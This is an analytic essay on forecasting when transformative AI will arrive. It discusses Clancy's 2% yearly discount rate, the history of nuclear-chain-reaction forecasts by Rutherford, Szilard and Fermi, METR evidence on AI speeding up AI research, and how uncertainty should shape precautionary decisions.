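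Choosing the numbers is harder than combining them. Laplace's rule or one of Davidson's priors could supply the slow model, but the fast model needs a theory of how AI would speed up research, and nobody has statistics on how often such theories are right. The choice of weight matters a good deal, since the ten-year forecast would be 12% with 5% on the fast model and 37% with 50% on it.

### Clancy's 2% a year

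The economist Matt Clancy needed an estimate of this kind to judge whether faster science is worth having if it also helps terrorists engineer viruses. The answer depended partly on how long the past century's trends in income and health would continue. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024, first drafted in 2023), Clancy calls the period in which those trends hold the current "epistemic regime". It could end through explosive growth from AI, nuclear war, human extinction or anything else that made past trends useless as a guide.

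He put the chance of leaving the regime at about 2% a year, which is the sum of three estimates.

| Kind of break | Basis for the estimate | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | 27.5% by 2043, the midpoint of an Open Philanthropy panel's range of 10–45% | 1.6% |
| Human extinction from other causes | About 1 in 15 by 2100, from Toby Ord's figures | 0.08% |
| Major economic break | One since about 1700, in the 1930s | 0.3% |

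At 2% a year, the trends have an 18% chance of ending within ten years and an even chance of ending within 34.

Clancy uses the 2% as a discount rate. A benefit expected in 50 years counts for 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, of what it would otherwise be worth, because there is only a 36% chance that the trends behind the forecast will still hold. For the period before a break in those trends, he is thoroughly conservative and takes his estimates of what science does for income and health from the historical record. At first he also assumes that the pace of science does not affect what happens after a break, so he needs no theory of what the world would then be like. He drops that assumption when he considers extinction.

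Clancy could have chosen a much lower rate. Forecasts from the 2022 tournament on existential risk imply between 0.05% and 0.7% a year, and at 0.2% the trends would have a 50% chance of lasting another 350 years. He treats the same tournament as the best available guide to engineered pandemics, but departs from it here because its questions stopped at 2100 and covered only catastrophes and very fast growth, which are not the only ways the regime could end. The forecasters' poor results on AI since then are another reason to depart from it. But four-fifths of Clancy's own figure comes from the opinions of one funder's internal panel, whose members may take AI more seriously than most people do. Doubling the chance of an ordinary economic break would raise the total only to 2.3%.

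A constant rate also can't reflect new evidence. After ten uneventful years, Clancy's would still be 2%, whereas the average yearly chance in the two-model mixture would have fallen from 2.8% to 1.8%. This is a small flaw in a discount rate but a larger one in a forecast of AI, where the evidence changes every few months.

### Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi

Nuclear energy is the usual test case for whether experts can foresee unprecedented change. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read about the speech in a newspaper. Soon afterwards, as he recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968), it occurred to him that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough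 lump of it could sustain a chain reaction.

He then spent five years looking for the element. Beryllium seemed promising because of an error in the published mass of helium. He thought of testing all 92 elements, which would have included uranium, but Chaim Weizmann, the chemist and Zionist leader, could not raise the £2,000 Szilard needed. In 1938 Szilard tried indium, which also failed. On 21 December he asked the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent on the chain reaction secret, to withdraw it. That month, in Germany, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his request.

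Leo Szilard, the physicist who had foreseen the chain reaction, gave up on it just as other people were making it possible. He had the mechanism right but couldn't use it to predict the date. Even after he heard about fission, he thought nuclear power would cost too much, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*.

Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, at first answered Szilard's worries with "Nuts!" He explained that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, by which he meant 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. Despite his low estimate, Fermi set up an experiment to see whether splitting uranium released neutrons. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent some radium and ran another with Walter Zinn. They saw the neutrons in a single afternoon, on 3 March 1939.

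A chain reaction now looked just about possible, but several leading physicists still doubted that anyone would soon build a bomb. Weart argues in *Scientists with a secret* that they were right to doubt the kind of bomb they had in mind, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. The materials that worked were plutonium, which nobody had yet discovered, and the rare form of uranium, uranium-235, which hardly anyone had thought seriously about separating in large amounts. Experts can be right that every known way of building a technology will fail and still be wrong to conclude that nobody will build it soon.

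Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) defends Rutherford on similar grounds. He was talking about bombarding atoms with protons from an accelerator, which was a hopeless source of power. But according to a biography that Szilard's editors cite, he went further and said that we were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy and played down the prospect because he feared a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes his fear that the energy would be released before people had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, the moonshine remark is a reason to be careful with experts' public statements rather than a failed forecast.

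### What one case can prove

People who warn about AI still tell this story, for example in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* from If Anyone Builds It. The essay *Failures in technology forecasting* examines how Ord and Yudkowsky used it, along with Wilbur Wright's recollection that he once thought powered flight was 50 years away. It largely agrees with their conclusions but argues that the cases are weaker evidence than they appear. Fermi's 10% may have been a good forecast, since things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. We would need many of his forecasts to tell whether he was overconfident.

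The larger problem is how the cases were chosen. Anyone looking for experts who were badly wrong about technology will find a few, whether experts are wrong 1% of the time or 99% of the time, so finding them is very weak evidence of how often experts are wrong (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Four forecasts drawn at random would have been much more informative. A conservative could just as easily cite forecasts that predicted self-driving cars too early.

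One commenter on the essay pointed out that Rutherford could hardly have expected his remark to provoke the idea that refuted it, which is a sign of how unpredictable technology is. Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, argued that even hand-picked cases are informative if they come from a short list. If history contains about 100 important technologies, and nuclear weapons and aeroplanes both surprised nearly everyone, then the chance that the next one will do so is at least 2%.

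That is a sensible lower limit, provided that both cases really were surprises. It supports giving some weight to a break that most experts don't expect, but it doesn't show that such a break is likely or when it would come. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel published in 1914, and Szilard read it in 1932, but even he took it for fiction. Nobody could have known then which of the many strange things in novels would come true.

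### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Szilard and Zinn could answer their question in an afternoon because they knew exactly what to look for. A break in AI progress may be harder to recognise. Ord's essay for Forethought compares approaching AGI to hiking up into a cloud. The hikers notice a faint haze that slowly thickens, and they can't agree on when they entered the cloud. Later, they can all see that they are above it.

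The best early sign would be AI making AI research faster, because this separates the fast model from the slow one. Much of the evidence people cite for it, such as Claude's share of Anthropic's code, measures how much of the work AI does rather than how much faster research goes. Suppose writing code takes half of a research project's time and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time at all, research would go only twice as fast. AI could write nearly all of a company's code while experiments, decisions and waiting for chips took up most of the remaining time.

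METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is better evidence, because it measures results. But the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues attributed to AI is not yet proof of a break in the trend. If research stayed at 1.7 times its old speed, ten years of progress would take about six, and progress would still follow a trend, though a steeper one. The fast model requires the factor to keep rising, as better AI speeds up research and faster research improves AI.

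Evidence also suggests that the feedback is weak so far. METR's November figure for the doubling time of task lengths, 3.6 months, is no shorter than its January figure of 89 days (about 2.9 months) for models released since 2024, although the tasks had changed. METR and Epoch AI also found weaknesses in models' research ideas and judgement, which would limit progress once coding was fast. Researchers' own impressions are a poor guide, as METR's 2025 trial with programmers showed.

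How far this should move a forecaster depends on how surprising METR's finding would be if the slow model were true. Suppose a doubling of Anthropic's pace had a 50% chance under the fast model and a 10% chance under the slow one. The doubling is then five times as likely under the fast model, and the forecast in the earlier example rises from 21% to 40%. A forecaster who takes METR's caveats seriously might instead put the chance under the slow model at 25%. The doubling is then only twice as likely under the fast model, and the forecast rises to 28%.

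A second measurement would be more useful than further argument about the first. If AI's contribution rose from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of 3 within a year, without an unusual increase in staff or computing power, that would be strong evidence against the slow model. If it stayed at 1.7 for two years while AI systems kept improving, that would be strong evidence against the fast model. Forecasters on both sides could record their predictions now, so that neither can easily decide afterwards that the result was what they had expected.

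### Uncertainty and late dates

One objection is that nobody can foresee radical change, so forecasters should assume there won't be any for a long time. The best-known defence of not knowing is *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, by the economist Tyler Cowen (2023). In March 2023, when many people were arguing that AI might destroy humanity, he answered that "radical agnosticism is the correct response". He argued that because nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels foresaw what they would bring, all specific scenarios for AI are unlikely, including extinction. He also thought that people who keep working through the arguments talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is much easier to describe than a functioning world.

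Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He complains that people had reasoned the same way about AI timelines for years. They took their ignorance of the date as a reason to expect a late one, though things sometimes happen soon even when no one knows when to expect them.

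His main example is an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. Nobody could say what it would do, but hardly anyone would conclude that it was safe. Listing 100 things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill everybody, does not make the danger 1%, because the items aren't equally likely and a clever person can always add more. The same reasoning applies to when transformative AI will arrive. Any particular year is unlikely, but that is as true of 2080 as of 2030, so it isn't a reason to favour either.

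Base rates don't obviously support Cowen's argument. Someone could say that none of a hundred major inventions since agriculture has wiped out humanity. Alexander answers that more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times, which gives a base rate near 100%. He trusts neither figure, but argues that Cowen would need a reason to prefer one.

Alexander is less convincing when he says that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it 50%. A forecaster who knew nothing would then give 50% to arrival by 2030 and also 50% to arrival by 2100, which leaves no chance for the 70 years in between. A forecaster can't get a date from ignorance alone, but has to bring in something else, such as a base rate or a trend, and can then ask how much to trust it.

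He is also a little unfair to Cowen, who called AI a transformational advance, predicted great upheavals, and said that no "ongoing stasis" option was available. Cowen was quite confident that AI would lead somewhere new, though he was agnostic about where, so his view doesn't support conservatives who expect little change. But he also predicted that the good would considerably outweigh the bad, which is the kind of long-range forecast he says nobody can make.

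If a forecaster expects transformative AI to arrive late, greater uncertainty should usually raise the probability they give to an early arrival. Suppose a forecaster's median is 30 years away, with an 80% interval from 15 to 60 years, and the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The chance of arrival within ten years is about 2%. If the forecaster becomes much less certain and widens the interval to 5 to 180 years, while keeping the same median, that chance rises to 22%, and the chance of waiting more than a century rises from 1% to 19%. A conservative may have good reasons to move the median later as well, but greater uncertainty isn't one of them. Giving the next ten years a chance near zero requires knowing a good deal about them, which is inconsistent with saying that the future of AI is unknowable.

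### Conservative forecasts and cautious decisions

Szilard wrote that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative in 1939. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking every precaution.

Both uses of the word were reasonable, because one is about belief and the other about action. Yudkowsky made the same distinction in 2001 with the example of a toll bridge, for which a cautious accountant guesses low on traffic and a cautious engineer guesses high. He concluded that designers of safe AI should plan for a more powerful system than they expect, since a minivan can cross a bridge built for tanks but a bridge built for minivans may not hold a tank. Bensinger uses the example to argue that machine learning researchers who see their job only as making conservative predictions push the field towards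 greater risks.

A simple calculation shows how people with different forecasts can agree on what to do. Suppose that preparing for transformative AI costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 20 if it arrives. Preparing pays if

probability × 20 > 1

which is true of any probability above 5%. A sceptic at 10% expects to avert a loss of 2 and an enthusiast at 50% expects to avert a loss of 10, so both should prepare. They can go on arguing about the date, but the argument doesn't affect this decision.

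Szilard had used this kind of reasoning outside physics. In early 1933 he kept two packed suitcases in his room in Berlin, and around the start of April he took a nearly empty train to Vienna. The next day the same train was overcrowded, and the Nazis stopped it at the border and questioned all the passengers. His friend Michael Polanyi had expected civilised Germans to prevent anything really rough. Polanyi at first turned down a post in Manchester, partly because he would lose a year's work setting up a new laboratory. Someone as optimistic as Polanyi could reasonably have refused to emigrate, but would still have had good reason to pack a suitcase.

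The two forecasters disagree again if the preparation might not work. In 1939, for example, Szilard tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing their results on fission. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority until Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its results. According to Weart, the French could hardly believe that everyone would keep such an unusual agreement. They also feared losing the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. If a precaution has only a one-in-four chance of working, the threshold in the example rises from 5% to 1 / (20 × 0.25), or 20%, so the enthusiast should still take the precaution but the sceptic should not.

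The length of the commitment matters too. Suppose the cost of 1 recurs every year, and the sceptic's 10% and the enthusiast's 50% are forecasts for ten years. These correspond to yearly chances of about 1% and 7%. Each year, the sceptic would pay 1 to avert an expected loss of 0.2, while the enthusiast would pay 1 to avert an expected loss of 1.3. Timelines therefore matter less for one-off preparations, such as drawing up an emergency plan, than for ones with recurring costs, such as holding back a profitable technology.

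### Preparing for several dates

Ord's essay for Forethought argues that accepting a broad range of dates for transformative AI doesn't entitle people to choose whichever date they like from it. He compares someone who does this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because the experts also think it might not. He also argues against waiting for the uncertainty to go away, since it will probably last until transformative AI is upon us, and by then only crude responses will be possible.

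Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to prepare for an early arrival of transformative AI. He gives nearly the opposite advice to people who already work on AI risk, because he thinks they may be betting on early dates rather than hedging against them. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may be leading and different politicians will be in power, so plans that depend on today's arrangements could be useless. Slow projects can also be worth starting. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI has about a one-in-five chance of arriving before then, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He accepts that quicker work may still be more valuable, since fewer people are working on AI safety now than probably will be later, and an extra person can do more now.

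The main objection to hedging is that false alarms also do harm. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that attention to human extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, and asks how much individual liberty people should give up for a doubtful forecast. It favors dismissing long-range forecasts that come with low confidence. In EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cowen similarly complained that worried people are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

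Lost freedom and neglected problems belong in the calculation, and they can change the answer. If they raised a measure's total downside from 1 to 6, it would be worth taking only if the forecast event had a probability above 30%. But they do not justify ignoring every uncertain forecast, because an honest forecaster will nearly always have low confidence about the distant future. They are better reasons to prefer measures that have small downsides and are easy to reverse.

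False alarms can also make people stop listening. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten describes the complaint that people worried about models trained with 10²³ operations, then about models trained with 10²⁴, and both turned out to be safe. How much this counts against the people who raised the alarm depends on the probability they gave. If they gave each of four independent dangers a 5% chance, there was an 81% chance that none would occur, so their record is about what they should have expected. If they gave each one a 50% chance, the chance that none would occur was only 6%.

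Many people who raise an alarm never state a probability. Naming a single year is risky because, according to Ord, most listeners will feel free to complain once that year arrives and nothing has happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, because so many newspapers reported the scenario *AI 2027* as a firm prediction.
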